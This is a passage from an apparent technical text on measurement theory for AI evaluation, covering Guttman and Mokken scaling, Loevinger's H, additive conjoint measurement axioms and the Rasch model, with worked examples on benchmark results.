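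The Ferguson Committee, chaired by the physicist Allan Ferguson, debated the loudness scale for the British Association. Campbell asked why psychologists wouldn't accept that their measurements of loudness contradicted each other and couldn't be a basis for measurement. Luce and Suppes think the critics of that period were right that the classical models mostly don't suit psychology, but wrong to conclude that sound psychological measurement is impossible. That mistake doesn't undermine Campbell's objection about inconsistency, because we can check whether a set of numbers is consistent whether or not the things they describe can be joined.

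Someone may yet find an operation on AI models that satisfies the axioms for adding capability. Additive conjoint measurement can test for additive structure without such an operation. The psychologist Joel Michell argues that whether a mental attribute has additive structure is an empirical question, which psychologists have mostly left untested.

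## Guttman and Mokken scales

Tests for additive structure that use only order need an order to start with. The simplest order a response matrix could contain places models and items on a single line, with each model solving exactly the items below it. Psychologists call this pattern a *Guttman scale*, after Louis Guttman, who introduced it to psychology in 1944. On a benchmark that formed a Guttman scale, a model that scored 60 out of 100 would have solved the 60 easiest items and no others.

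### One line for models and items

In this table, three models and four items form a Guttman scale:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model Q | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model R | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

From bottom to top, the order on the line is item 1, R, item 2, Q, item 3, P, item 4. When the table's rows and columns follow this order, a staircase separates the ones from the zeros. *Counting Biorders* (Christophe, Doignon and Fiorini, 2003) lists several equivalent ways to check whether a table can be reordered to give such a staircase. The easiest is to look for two models that each solve an item the other fails. If there are none, the models and items fit on one line, and the relation "solves" is a *biorder*. A fourth model that solved only item 4 would break the pattern, because P solves item 1 and fails item 4.

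In symbols, a biorder requires that for all models a and b and all items x and y,

if a solves x and b solves y, then a solves y or b solves x.

Ducamp and Falmagne (1969), in *Composite measurement*, proved the representation theorem for finite sets. "Solves" is a biorder if and only if there are numbers f for the models and g for the items such that

a solves x if and only if f(a) > g(x).

One direction of the proof is short. Suppose the numbers exist, but a solves x and fails y, while b solves y and fails x. Then f(a) > g(x) ≥ f(b) > g(y) ≥ f(a), so f(a) would be greater than itself.

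For the other direction, suppose no two models each solve an item that the other fails. Then of any two models, one solves everything the other solves, so the inclusion order ranks every pair. Let a's score f(a) be the number of items it solves. Let g(x) be the highest score of any model that fails x, or 0 if every model solves x. If a solves x and b fails it, then a solves everything that b solves, plus x, so a has the higher score. Every model that solves x therefore outscores every model that fails it, as the theorem requires. In the table, f is 3, 2 and 1 for P, Q and R, and g is 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the four items.

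These numbers represent only the joint order of models and items, so applying the same strictly increasing function to both leaves the comparisons unchanged. P, Q and R could just as well be 50, 49 and 1, with the items at 0, 10, 49.5 and 60. Q would then be almost level with P instead of midway between P and R. The order may also be incomplete. If every model either solves both of two items or fails both, the table doesn't show which is harder, and only a new model could separate them.

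The share of possible tables that meet the condition falls quickly as the tables grow. For two models and two items, 14 of the 16 possible tables are biorders. By Christophe and colleagues' counts, the share is less than 1 per cent for five models and five items, and about one in 165,000 for six models and eight items. A large response matrix that passed the test would therefore be strong evidence of a common order.

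Several Guttman scales together can represent a table that doesn't fit a single scale. Doignon, Ducamp and Falmagne (1984), in *On realizable biorders and the biorder dimension of a relation*, defined the *bidimension* of a table as the smallest number of scales needed. With two scales, for example, a model might solve an item only if it has enough mathematical skill and enough reading skill. But a careless mistake can also increase the bidimension. *Towards Ordinal Data Science* (2023) describes Guttman scales as common in practice, but often only up to some noise.

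### Mokken's two probabilistic versions

An AI model may solve an item on one run and fail it on the next. In 1971 the political scientist Rob Mokken proposed a version of Guttman's idea that replaces "solves" with a probability of solving. Its basic form, *monotone homogeneity*, makes three assumptions, which *Measuring What Matters in Trial Operations* sets out for a questionnaire about clinical trials:

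- *Unidimensionality*: all the items depend on one underlying trait.
- *Local independence*: among respondents with the same amount of the trait, the result on one item doesn't affect the result on another.
- *Monotonicity*: the chance of solving an item never falls as the trait increases.

Local independence would fail if some AI models had seen a block of questions during training. Those models would tend to solve the whole block, whatever their ability.

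Under monotone homogeneity, an evaluator can order models by total score. A model with more of the trait is at least as likely to pass each item, so its expected total is at least as high. Chance can still reverse the order of two models with similar levels of the trait. The total gives only an order, so a gap of ten items needn't represent the same difference in the trait at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

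*Double monotonicity* adds a condition on the items, which must have the same order of difficulty for every model. Two items can satisfy monotone homogeneity without meeting this condition:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Item x | 20% | 90% |
| Item y | 40% | 60% |

The stronger model does better on both items, but y is easier for the weaker model and x is easier for the stronger one. Averaged over the two models, x looks slightly easier, with a success rate of 55 per cent against 50 for y. A "hard subset" of a benchmark chosen using such averages would include items that are hard for some models and easy for others. Only double monotonicity ensures that items have the same order of difficulty for every model. The Rasch model is stricter still, because it also fixes the shape of the curve that relates ability to success.

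An evaluator could run each model many times and count an item as solved if the success rate reaches some threshold. Lowering the threshold step by step produces a series of tables, each contained in the next, and *Chain Representations of Nested Families of Biorders* (Bouyssou and Doignon, 2019) studies such series. If monotone homogeneity holds, each table is a Guttman scale, because the stronger of two models reaches the threshold wherever the weaker one does. The order of the items may still change with the threshold. For example, the weaker model might solve y but not x at a threshold of 30 per cent, which makes y the easier item, while the stronger model solves x but not y at 80 per cent, which makes x easier. Double monotonicity rules out such reversals.

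Human questionnaires often fail the stricter condition, which requires a common item order. *The Slovak Revised Dyadic Adjustment Scale* reports no significant violations of monotonicity in a 14-item questionnaire for couples, but it reports some violations of item order and describes these as frequent in psychological scales.

### Loevinger's H

Mokken measured how close a set of items comes to a Guttman scale with a coefficient that the psychologist Jane Loevinger published in 1947. A *Guttman error* occurs when a respondent solves the harder of two items and fails the easier one. Loevinger's H compares the number of errors with the number that would occur if the two items were unrelated:

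H = 1 − (observed errors) / (errors expected by chance).

Suppose that of 100 models, 80 solve an easy item and 40 solve a hard one. If the items were unrelated, a fifth of the 40 models that solve the hard item would fail the easy one, which is 8 models. If only 4 do, H is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5. The full results are:

| | Solves the hard item | Fails the hard item | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the easy item | 36 | 44 | 80 |
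| Fails the easy item | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

H is also the ratio of two items' covariance to the largest covariance possible given how many models solve each item. It is 1 for a perfect Guttman pair and 0 for unrelated items. In the example, 32 models would be expected to solve both items by chance, and at most 40 could. The actual number is 36, so H is 0.5. To calculate H for a whole benchmark, an evaluator divides the total observed errors over all pairs of items by the total expected errors and subtracts the result from 1. Doing the same with only the pairs that include a particular item gives that item's coefficient.

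*Patient Assessment of Chronic Illness Care produces measurements along a single dimension* gives Mokken's rules of thumb. A scale is weak if H is between 0.3 and 0.4, moderate between 0.4 and 0.5, and strong at 0.5 or above. Under monotone homogeneity, H can't be negative except by chance, but a positive H doesn't prove that monotone homogeneity holds.

H also depends on how widely the models vary in ability. Suppose the 100 models consist of 50 weak and 50 strong ones:

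| | Solve the easy item | Solve the hard item | Solve only the hard item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 weak models | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 strong models | 45 | 40 | 4 |
| All 100 | 80 | 40 | 4 |

Overall, H is still 0.5. But among the strong models, a tenth fail the easy item, so by chance we would expect 4 of the 40 that solve the hard item to fail the easy one. 4 do, so H among the strong models is 0. The two items separate strong models from weak ones but give no evidence of an order among the strong ones. Items that form a "strong scale" across a large leaderboard may therefore not form a scale among the few models a buyer is considering.

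### Success curves on four benchmarks

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ZipBench*, looked for Mokken's pattern in AI results. Their method shrinks a benchmark to a small set of items that preserves the models' scores. Part of the mathematical argument for the method assumes monotone responses along one dimension. They checked this assumption on MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro, and two tests of everyday reasoning, HellaSwag and Winogrande. On each, they ran 20 models repeatedly, ordered the items by estimated difficulty and plotted each model's success rate along that order.

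The curves had the same form on all four benchmarks. Each model did well on the easiest items and badly on the hardest, with performance dropping near a threshold that was at a higher difficulty for stronger models. Huang and colleagues conclude that, apart from noise, better models solve the items weaker models solve and more.

However, they estimated the items' difficulty from models' responses, so an item counted as easy if models had tended to solve it. They don't report whether the 20 plotted models were among those used for the estimate. If they were, the curves would slope downwards even without real differences in difficulty. If 20 models answered every item by flipping a coin, about 2 per cent of the items would get at least 15 right answers, and about 2 per cent would get 5 or fewer. If an evaluator then sorted the items by the number of right answers, the models would average at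 least 75 per cent at the easy end and at most 25 per cent at the hard end.

Real benchmarks surely contain easier and harder items, and the artefact could not explain a fall from near 100 per cent to near zero. But its size is hard to judge unless an evaluator estimates difficulty from some models and plots the curves of others.

The trend lines also hide differences in which items each model solved, because each line is a moving average over items of similar difficulty. If two models solved opposite halves of the items at every level of difficulty, their trend lines would be identical, even though each would have solved hundreds of items that the other failed. The plots mark individual items too, but finding these differences requires matching items across two models' plots. Counting Guttman errors would detect them directly.

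Huang and colleagues accept that a benchmark mixing separate skills can violate the assumption. In their example, half the items test language and half test mathematics, so two models with the same score may have opposite strengths. When a benchmark has several official metrics, they therefore shrink it separately for each one. The same concern applies to MMLU, which has one overall score but covers 57 subjects. Their method also represents each model and each item with five numbers, whereas placing them on a single line would require only one. Five was among the best settings they tried.

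### Using a common order to find faulty items

Evaluators can also assume a common order exists and look for items that don't fit it. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) uses this approach to find items with a wrong answer key, faulty grading, ambiguous wording or content that doesn't belong in the test. If all the items depend on one trait, models that solve one item should be more likely to solve another.

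For each pair of items, the method predicts the results on one from the results on the other, using the best prediction that never falls as the other result rises. It calculates the share of the variance that this prediction explains and gives it a sign for the direction of the relationship. An item's score is the average of these signed values over all the other items, and human reviewers check the lowest-scoring items first.

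Hardy and colleagues applied this to responses from HELM and compared the ranking with lists of faulty items from earlier studies. They report the chance that a randomly chosen faulty item ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one, which would be 0.5 for guessing:

| Statistic | High school mathematics | GSM8K (school word problems) | MMLU (five subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardy and colleagues' coefficient | 0.908 | 0.873 | 0.861 |
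| Ordinary correlation between items | 0.889 | 0.872 | 0.865 |

Both statistics work well, which is evidence that sound items share an order that faulty items disturb. The small difference between them is unsurprising, because when items are scored right or wrong and the correlation is positive, the best non-decreasing prediction explains a share of the variance equal to the squared correlation.

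The evidence for a single scale is weaker than these figures suggest. Detecting faulty items only requires that they fit worse than sound ones, which could happen even if the sound items fit each other poorly. Some of the earlier studies' labels may also come from statistical flagging instead of expert review. Where that flagging used the same kind of response data, the detection results would agree with the labels partly for that reason.

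The method also assumes a dominant order. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that it may flag too many items if a benchmark measures several distinct things, and in that case they recommend applying it within topics. Suppose a test has 90 algebra items and 10 geometry items, and the two skills are unrelated. A sound geometry item would look faulty because it would be compared with 90 algebra items and only 9 other geometry items.

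Differences in difficulty cause a similar problem. In the example with 100 models, the correlation between the easy and hard items explains only 4 per cent of the variance, although H is 0.5. Even if no model made a Guttman error, it would explain only 17 per cent, because 80 models solve the easy item and 40 solve the hard one. Items that are much easier or harder than the rest can therefore look suspicious without being faulty. H corrects for differences in difficulty, but it was worse at detecting faulty items than Hardy and colleagues' own coefficient. When they compared more than 100 statistics on random samples of 50 respondents and 200 items, H had an average rank of 35 and their coefficient had an average rank of 13.

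They suggest that one dimension may dominate in language models because developers train all of them to predict internet text. The result on five MMLU subjects is consistent with this. But all five use multiple-choice questions, so the result doesn't show that the same order extends to tasks such as repairing software.

### Strong models that fail easy items

When a capable AI model fails a task that people find simple, that doesn't by itself violate a Guttman or Mokken scale, because the order of difficulty comes from the models' results, not from what people find easy. A violation requires a weaker model to solve a task that a stronger model fails. If every model struggles with visual computer tasks, as METR's much shorter time horizons on them suggest, those tasks belong higher on the scale.

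Large leaderboards contain many such cases. *BenchScope* analysed a composite of six benchmarks in which the leading model ranked 441st on MATH. Each of the 440 models that ranked higher on MATH must have solved some items that the leader failed. The leader had a higher average than each of these models, so it must have scored higher than each on at least one other benchmark and solved items there that the other model failed. The leader and each of the 440 models therefore violate the biorder condition, so the six benchmarks together can't form a Guttman scale.

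Mokken's version tolerates violations that arise by chance, and some of the 440 models may have beaten the leader on MATH only narrowly. But monotone homogeneity requires the stronger of two models to have at least as good a chance of success on every item. If one model reliably leads on some items and the other on different items, no common scale fits both, and the two are also incomparable under dominance. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each led on one of Epoch's two subject scores. If those leads are real, no single Mokken scale covers both mathematics and software engineering.

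Differences between model families can also appear within one subject. In *FormInv*, whether GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet did better depended on how the mathematics problems were reworded. If each company's training produces its own pattern of errors, the items' order of difficulty varies between families, which violates double monotonicity. The most extreme reversals came from very small groups of items, so they justify testing for the effect on larger sets but don't prove it.

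These reversals are compatible with the smooth curves in *ZipBench*, because the models it tests span a wide range of ability. As with dominance, closely matched models are the hardest to order, so an evaluator who wants to know whether a benchmark orders the leading models should calculate H for those models alone.

### How many models count as independent

Psychologists usually apply Mokken's methods to hundreds or thousands of people answering a few dozen questions. AI evaluations instead test a few models on many questions. MMLU has 14,042 items, and Huang and colleagues tested their shortened version on 20 models. For several other benchmarks, they had only six or seven models.

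With so few models, H for a single pair of items is almost meaningless. Suppose 16 of 20 models solve an easy item and 8 solve a hard one, the same proportions as before. We would expect 1.6 Guttman errors by chance. H is 1 with no errors, 0.375 with one, and −0.25 with two, so one answer from one model can move the pair from a perfect scale to a weak one. Pooling thousands of pairs reduces this noise, but every pair uses results from the same 20 models, so more items can't fully make up for too few models.

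Related models make the problem worse. Many entries on a leaderboard share training data and mistakes, because developers release several sizes and versions of a model and others adapt open models. Suppose 20 entries are four families of five near-identical models. Three families solve an easy item and two solve a hard one, and the items are unrelated. There is a 50 per cent chance that both families that solve the hard item also solve the easy one, which gives no errors and an H of 1. If all 20 models were independent, with the same totals of 15 and 10, the chance would be only 1.6 per cent.

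Relatedness can also lower H. In the other half of cases, a whole family solves the hard item and fails the easy one. This produces five errors when 2.5 are expected by chance, so H is −1. One shared mistake then looks like five independent pieces of evidence against a common order.

Huang and colleagues assume in one theorem that models' scores are independent, and call this a "working idealization". They also note that some open leaderboards include many adapted versions of other models. Keeping one model from each family would make the independence assumption more plausible but leave far fewer models. It would also require deciding what counts as a family, since models from different companies may learn from much of the same text.

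## Additive conjoint measurement

A Guttman or Mokken scale orders models and items but gives no distances between them. Additive conjoint measurement is a theory of when an order is enough to determine distances too. It applies when two factors together produce an outcome, and people can rank the outcomes but have no measure of either factor. In AI evaluation, the factors could be the model and the group of items, and the outcome could be the share of the group that the model solves.

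The economist Gérard Debreu published a version of additive conjoint measurement in 1960, and R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey independently published another in 1964. Luce and Suppes write that Debreu wanted to show economists how indifference curves, which join combinations of goods that a consumer values equally, could yield an interval scale of utility. Debreu's *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* relies on a theorem by the mathematician Gerhard Thomsen about families of parallel lines. If two factors add, the levels along both axes of a graph can be spaced so that the curves of equal outcome become parallel straight lines. Luce and Tukey reached the same kind of result through algebra.

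### The axioms and the theorem

Write (a, x) for the result of model a on item group x. The theory asks whether there are scores φ for the models and ψ for the groups such that

(a, x) ≿ (b, y) if and only if φ(a) + ψ(x) ≥ φ(b) + ψ(y).

Here ψ is a group's easiness. Five axioms, together with the requirement that each factor makes some difference, guarantee that such scores exist:

| Axiom | Requirement |
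|---|---|
| Weak order | any two cells are comparable, and the order is transitive |
| Independence, or single cancellation | (a, x) ≿ (b, x) if and only if (a, y) ≿ (b, y), and (a, x) ≿ (a, y) if and only if (b, x) ≿ (b, y) |
| Double cancellation | if (a, y) ≿ (b, x) and (b, z) ≿ (c, y), then (a, z) ≿ (c, x) |
| Solvability | for any cell (a, x), every other group y has some model b with (b, y) ~ (a, x), and every other model b has some group y with (b, y) ~ (a, x) |
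| Archimedean condition | enough equal steps along one factor, however small, exceed any difference |

Independence means that if we draw a curve of each model's results across the groups, the curves never cross. Double cancellation is named for the two terms that cancel. If the scores exist, its two premises become φ(a) + ψ(y) ≥ φ(b) + ψ(x) and φ(b) + ψ(z) ≥ φ(c) + ψ(y). Adding these and cancelling φ(b) and ψ(y) gives the conclusion, φ(a) + ψ(z) ≥ φ(c) + ψ(x).

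The equal steps in the Archimedean condition come from ties in performance. Suppose group y is slightly easier than group x. If model b does as well on x as model a does on y, then b is ahead of a by the difference in easiness between x and y. A model c that does as well on x as b does on y is ahead of b by the same amount, and so on. These models form a standard sequence, constructed without joining any models together.

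Luce (1965), in *A "Fundamental" Axiomatization of Multiplicative Power Relations Among Three Variables*, does not include independence among its axioms, because solvability and double cancellation imply it. Suppose model a does at least as well as model b on x. By solvability, some model f does as well on y as b does on x. Then (a, x) ≿ (f, y) and (f, y) ≿ (b, x), so double cancellation gives (a, y) ≿ (b, y).

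By the uniqueness part of the theorem, any other scores that fit have the form φ′ = rφ + s and ψ′ = rψ + t, with the same positive r in both. Models and groups therefore each get an interval scale, and the two scales share a unit. It would make sense to say that the gap between models a and b is twice the gap between b and c, or that it equals the gap between two groups of items. Taking exponentials turns the sums into products, which represent the order equally well.

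Luce (1996), in *The Ongoing Dialog between Empirical Science and Measurement Theory*, explains how the proof defines addition using ties. Suppose a baseline model solves 20 per cent of a hard group and 35 per cent of a medium one. Model b solves 35 per cent of the hard group, which ties with the baseline's score on the medium group, so b's lead over the baseline equals the gap between the two groups. Model a solves 50 per cent of the hard group and 65 per cent of the medium one. If model d solves 65 per cent of the hard group, it ties with a's score on the medium group, so d's lead over the baseline is the sum of a's lead and b's. The axioms ensure that this operation satisfies the conditions for extensive measurement, so the earlier theorem about rods can be used to assign numbers to the leads.

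### A table that no scores can fit

Suppose three models have these success rates on three groups of items:

| | Group x | Group y | Group z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model a | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| Model b | 20% | 35% | 60% |
| Model c | 50% | 55% | 70% |

Model c beats b and b beats a on every group, and every model does best on group z and worst on group x. Independence therefore holds, and an evaluator who looked only at these rankings would find nothing wrong.

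Model a does better on y than b does on x (30 against 20), so moving from x to y is worth more than moving from a to b. Similarly, b does better on z than c does on y (60 against 55), so moving from y to z is worth more than moving from b to c. If the scores were additive, moving from x to z would therefore be worth more than moving from a to c, and a would do better on z than c does on x. It does worse (40 against 50), so no additive scores can represent these results.

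An increasing transformation of the percentages can't repair this, because it doesn't change the order of the nine cells. Unequal gaps in percentage points are not evidence against additivity. If one model scores 10, 20 and 40 per cent on three groups and another scores 20, 40 and 80, the second model's lead grows from 10 points to 40, but it always scores twice as much, so the logarithms of the scores are additive.

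Confirming the violation would also take a lot of data. With 100 items per group, b's score on z exceeds c's score on y by 5 points, which is only about 0.7 standard errors. An evaluator would need about 750 items per group for a gap of that size to be statistically significant at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

### What a small table can't settle

Even with exact success rates, a three-by-three table that satisfies independence can easily pass double cancellation by luck. Nine unequal numbers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, of which 1,512, or 1 in 240, satisfy independence. Fixing the order of the models and of the groups leaves 42 of these, and 36 of the 42 satisfy double cancellation. If all 42 were equally likely, the table would pass six times out of seven.

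Three psychological studies of people's agreement with sets of six statements found that the cancellation axioms held, but Joel Michell calculated that a random order of the kind they tested would pass 59 per cent of the time. A later study with eight statements found violations. Larger tables are a harder test, since a four-by-four table contains 16 three-by-three tables and a five-by-five table contains 100.

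A table that satisfies double cancellation may still not determine the scores precisely. If model c solved 38 per cent of group x instead of 50, the table above would satisfy double cancellation. Scores of 0, 2 and 8 for the models and 0, 4 and 11 for the groups would then reproduce the order of all nine cells, but so would 0, 2 and 30 for the models and 0, 4 and 33 for the groups. The gap between b and c is three times the gap between a and b in the first solution and fourteen times in the second. Every solution makes the b–c gap the larger of the two, which is more information than a ranking provides but much less than an interval scale provides. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* studies the special cases in which a finite table determines the scores, apart from unit and zero.

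Larger tables need further axioms. In 1964 Dana Scott gave the full condition for a finite table. It applies to any list of comparisons in which the first cell ranks at or above the second. If every model and every group appears as often among the first cells as among the second, the additive scores on the two sides have the same total, so none of the comparisons can be strict. *A Basic Set of Cancellation Violating Sequences for Finite Two-Dimensional Non-Additive Measurement* (2023) restates this for strict orders, which have additive scores exactly when no list of strict comparisons balances in this way. Independence covers lists of two comparisons, and double cancellation covers lists of three.

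This table needs a list of four:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 20% | 25% | 35% |
| Model B | 15% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Model C | 45% | 55% | 65% | 80% |
| Model D | 60% | 70% | 75% | 85% |

The table satisfies independence, and all 16 of its three-by-three subtables satisfy double cancellation. But A scores higher on group 2 than B does on group 1, B higher on group 3 than A on group 4, D higher on group 1 than C on group 2, and C higher on group 4 than D on group 3. If each score were ordered by the sum of a model value and a group value, adding these four inequalities would make a total larger than itself, because each model and each group appears once on each side. The table therefore has no additive representation.

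For a table of any given size, an evaluator only has to check lists up to a certain length. *A minimal set of cancellation violating sequences for finite two-dimensional non-additive measurement* (Li and Ng, 2016) addresses the problem of finding that length, which the decision theorist Peter Fishburn had left open for some small tables.

Solvability would make the longer lists unnecessary, but no one can check it directly. It is false in a finite table, because nothing else in the table matches the best model's result on the easiest group. It therefore has to be a claim about all possible models and items, and failing to find a matching model doesn't show that nobody could build one. The Archimedean condition can't be checked directly either, because it concerns sequences of any length. Evaluators can only test what the two axioms imply for the cells they have, which is Scott's condition.

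Solvability may hold for one factor and not the other. Evaluators can write items of almost any difficulty, for example, but have a fixed list of models. *Two Factor Conjoint Measurement With One Solvable Component* proves that in this situation cancellation axioms of every order are needed in general, so no fixed set of checks is enough for every case.

### Pairs of factors in AI evaluation

The most obvious pair of factors is model and item. One run on one item gives only a 1 or a 0, which leaves most cells tied, so the cells have to be success rates over groups of items or repeated runs. The factors don't interact if no model has a special advantage on some of the groups. For success rates, independence amounts to Mokken's double monotonicity. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each lead the other in one of mathematics and software engineering, which would violate it if both leads are real.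 Groups of easier and harder items within one subject are more likely to satisfy it, provided the evaluator forms them without using the results under test. The Rasch model assumes additivity.

Model and inference budget, meaning how much computing time or how many attempts a model gets, is a second possible pair. The two are exactly additive in the idealised case of independent attempts at one task with a perfect checker:

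| | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 4 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 50% of the time | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| Succeeds 20% of the time | 20% | 36% | 59% |

For a success rate p, −ln(1 − p) adds over attempts, so the total equals the number of attempts times the value for one attempt. Taking logarithms again turns this product into the sum of a score for the model and a score for the number of attempts.

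Averaging over many tasks can destroy the additive structure. A model that always solves the same half of the tasks scores 50 per cent however many attempts it gets, while a model with a 40 per cent chance on every task scores 40, 64 and 87 per cent with one, two and four attempts. Which model ranks first depends on the number of attempts, so independence fails.

Training compute and training data make a third pair, in which each cell is the test result of a model trained with those amounts. A developer can choose any amount of either, so solvability is more plausible here than for a fixed list of models, although filling each cell means paying for a training run. The factors would interact if one limited the other, for example if ten times the compute made no difference with a small data set but raised the score with a large one. The two amounts of compute would then tie with the small data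 set but not with the large one, which violates independence. The axioms might still hold over a range in which both factors matter.

Compute and data also have units that add, such as arithmetic operations and words, and Luce's 1965 paper connects scales based on such units with conjoint scales. In the paper's example, ranking moving objects by kinetic energy gives scores to mass and speed without using their usual units, and a further axiom makes those scores powers of the usual quantities. For training, one instance of that axiom would be that doubling the compute has the same effect as quadrupling the data, whatever the starting point. The scores would then be power functions of compute and data, which an evaluator could test using ties between training runs. The scores would represent contributions to the result on one test, and on a different test, doubling the compute might have the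 same effect as a different increase in data.

A third factor can make testing easier. Luce and Suppes note that with three or more factors, a suitably generalised form of independence implies the Thomsen condition, which is double cancellation for ties. An evaluator who varies model, item group and budget could therefore check whether the model-and-group combinations keep the same order at every budget, and do the same for the other pairs of factors. The proof still requires solvability or a similar condition.

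### The dispute over practical use

Psychologists have rarely used the theory to build scales. In 1992 the psychologist Norman Cliff called it a revolution that never happened. *Is Error Fatal to Interval Measurement?* quotes a later remark by Cliff that test data don't give compelling evidence for interval scales because of the amount of error. The axioms describe an exact order, so one misplaced cell violates them. Researchers with noisy data therefore need a statistical test that distinguishes real violations from chance ones.

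Günter Trendler goes further and argues that conjoint measurement is practically useless. *Controversies in the theory of measurement in mathematical psychology*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, reproduces the abstract of Trendler's 2019 paper *Conjoint measurement undone*. Trendler claims that the magnitude of a quantity that can't be physically added can be determined only through another indicator that is already quantitative, as a thermometer uses the length of a column of mercury. Conjoint measurement would then have no advantage over derived measurement. A reader of the blog reconstructs a wider argument from Trendler's work, that psychologists can't manipulate attitudes or abilities well enough to establish the lawful relations that measurement needs.

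In *Conjoint measurement underdone*, Michell (2019) replies that Trendler confuses standard sequences, which people construct, with series of equal magnitudes, which any quantity contains. A three-metre rod has three equal parts whether or not anyone has made a ruler. *The cat came back* (2012) makes a related objection, that an earlier paper by Trendler conflates what must be true with what someone must know.

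Michell is right about testing, since the table for models a, b and c refuted additive scores without any standard sequence or other indicator. Trendler's objection is stronger when someone wants the numerical scores themselves. Without models spaced finely enough to make a standard sequence, the altered version of that table allowed the ratio of two gaps to be three in one solution and fourteen in another, and other solutions were possible.

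Experimental control is easier with AI models than with people. Evaluators can run the same fixed model thousands of times without it learning or getting tired, and they can set its budget exactly. A developer can also train models of intermediate size to fill gaps in a sequence. These advantages remove some of the reasons psychologists have found the axioms hard to test, but they do not make the order of the cells additive.

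Defenders accept that the theory has had fewer applications than its founders hoped. Luce's 1996 review names three uses. The theory formalises the study of trade-offs that leave an outcome unchanged, which psychologists and economists were already doing. Businesses use related methods to estimate how customers value a product's features, and theories of choice under risk rest partly on conjoint axioms. David Krantz used the theory in the formal proof behind prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of risky decisions. The business methods are weak evidence that the axioms hold, because analysts usually assume that the features' values add up and then estimate those values.

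Studies of hearing provide better evidence, with the intensities of a sound at the left and right ears as the two factors. Earlier experiments had rejected double cancellation for loudness, the attribute the Ferguson Committee debated. In 2005 Ragnar Steingrimsson and Luce instead tested the Thomsen condition, which avoids redundant comparisons, and listeners' judgments supported it.

Defenders also value the axioms because, when a set of scores doesn't fit, the axiom that fails shows which use of the scores is unsafe. If independence fails, even the ranking of models depends on which items or budget the evaluator chose. If independence holds and double cancellation fails, as for models a, b and c, the ranking is the same on every group, but no single set of gaps between the models fits the results.

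## Whether the Rasch model turns benchmark results into measurement

The Rasch model assumes the additive structure that conjoint measurement tests for. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published it in 1960 for scoring intelligence and attainment tests, and evaluators now fit it to AI benchmarks. If p is the probability that AI model a solves item x, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ(a) − δ(x),

where θ(a) is the AI model's ability and δ(x) is the item's difficulty. AI models with abilities 2, 1 and 0 would have these success rates on items of difficulty 0, 1 and 2:

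| | Item x | Item y | Item z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| Model B | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| Model C | 50% | 27% | 12% |

A's probability of success is 15 percentage points higher than B's on item x and 23 points higher on the others, but A's odds of success are 2.72 times B's on every item. Rasch called this property *specific objectivity*, because the comparison between A and B doesn't depend on which items the evaluator chose.

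As Zeileis (2024) explains in *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance*, the probability of a correct answer depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so the zero is arbitrary, as with Bradley–Terry ratings. Doubling every ability and difficulty does change the probabilities, so the formula fixes the unit, whereas the theorem on conjoint measurement leaves it free.

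### Why a sufficient total score implies the Rasch model

Most benchmarks summarise an AI model by its total score. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) show in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that the Rasch model must hold if this total is a *sufficient statistic* for ability and results on different items are independent for any given ability. The total is sufficient if, once we know it, the pattern of right and wrong answers gives no further information about ability.

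The proof compares patterns of answers that have the same total. Suppose an AI model solves exactly one of items x and y. The chance that it solves only x, divided by the chance that it solves only y, equals its odds on x divided by its odds on y. If the total contains all the information about ability, this ratio must be the same for every AI model. In the table above, when A, B or C solves exactly one of the two items, that item is x 73 per cent of the time.

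The difference between an AI model's log-odds on x and on y is therefore the same for every model. An evaluator can derive the Rasch formula by picking one item as a reference, defining each model's ability as its log-odds on that item, and defining the difficulty of every other item by its constant difference in log-odds from the reference.

The last step is a definition, which leaves room for a dispute that *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes. Some researchers hold that it is meaningful to say that one student's odds of solving a class of items are twice another's. Others object, as described earlier, that fitted abilities are only ordinal. Both can be right. If the Rasch model holds, A's odds are 2.72 times B's whatever numbers we assign to their abilities. But the claim that A is as far ahead of B as B is of C also needs the convention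 that ability and difficulty combine by subtraction, much as measuring length with rods needs the convention that lengths combine by addition.

Evaluators who report only an average score may be treating it as sufficient, but reporting it doesn't make it so.

### When some items discriminate more than others

The *two-parameter model* gives each item a discrimination α, a positive number that sets how sharply success rises with ability:

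ln(p / (1 − p)) = α(x) (θ(a) − δ(x)).

An AI model with higher ability is still more likely to solve every item, so the order of the AI models is the same on all items. But the order of the items can differ between AI models. In the earlier double monotonicity example, a weaker AI model solves item x 20 per cent of the time and item y 40 per cent, while a stronger one solves x 90 per cent of the time and y 60 per cent. The log-odds rise by 3.58 on x and by 0.81 on y, so the two-parameter model fits these rates exactly if x discriminates about 4.4 times as strongly as y. Independence requires the AI models to have the same order on every item and the items to have the same order for every AI model. The items fail this requirement, so no additive scores can represent the table.

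The sufficient statistic is also no longer the total score but a count of solved items weighted by their discrimination, so two AI models with the same number of right answers can have different estimated abilities. In their textbook *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2026) treat this as a trade-off. The Rasch model justifies the use of total scores, while item response models with more parameters describe the data more flexibly.

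Wright (1985), in *Additivity in Psychological Measurement*, preferred the Rasch model because it constructs additive units, and he saw obstacles to constructing them with more than one parameter per item. People in this tradition treat misfit as information about the items or the people answering them, and don't change the model to fit the data.

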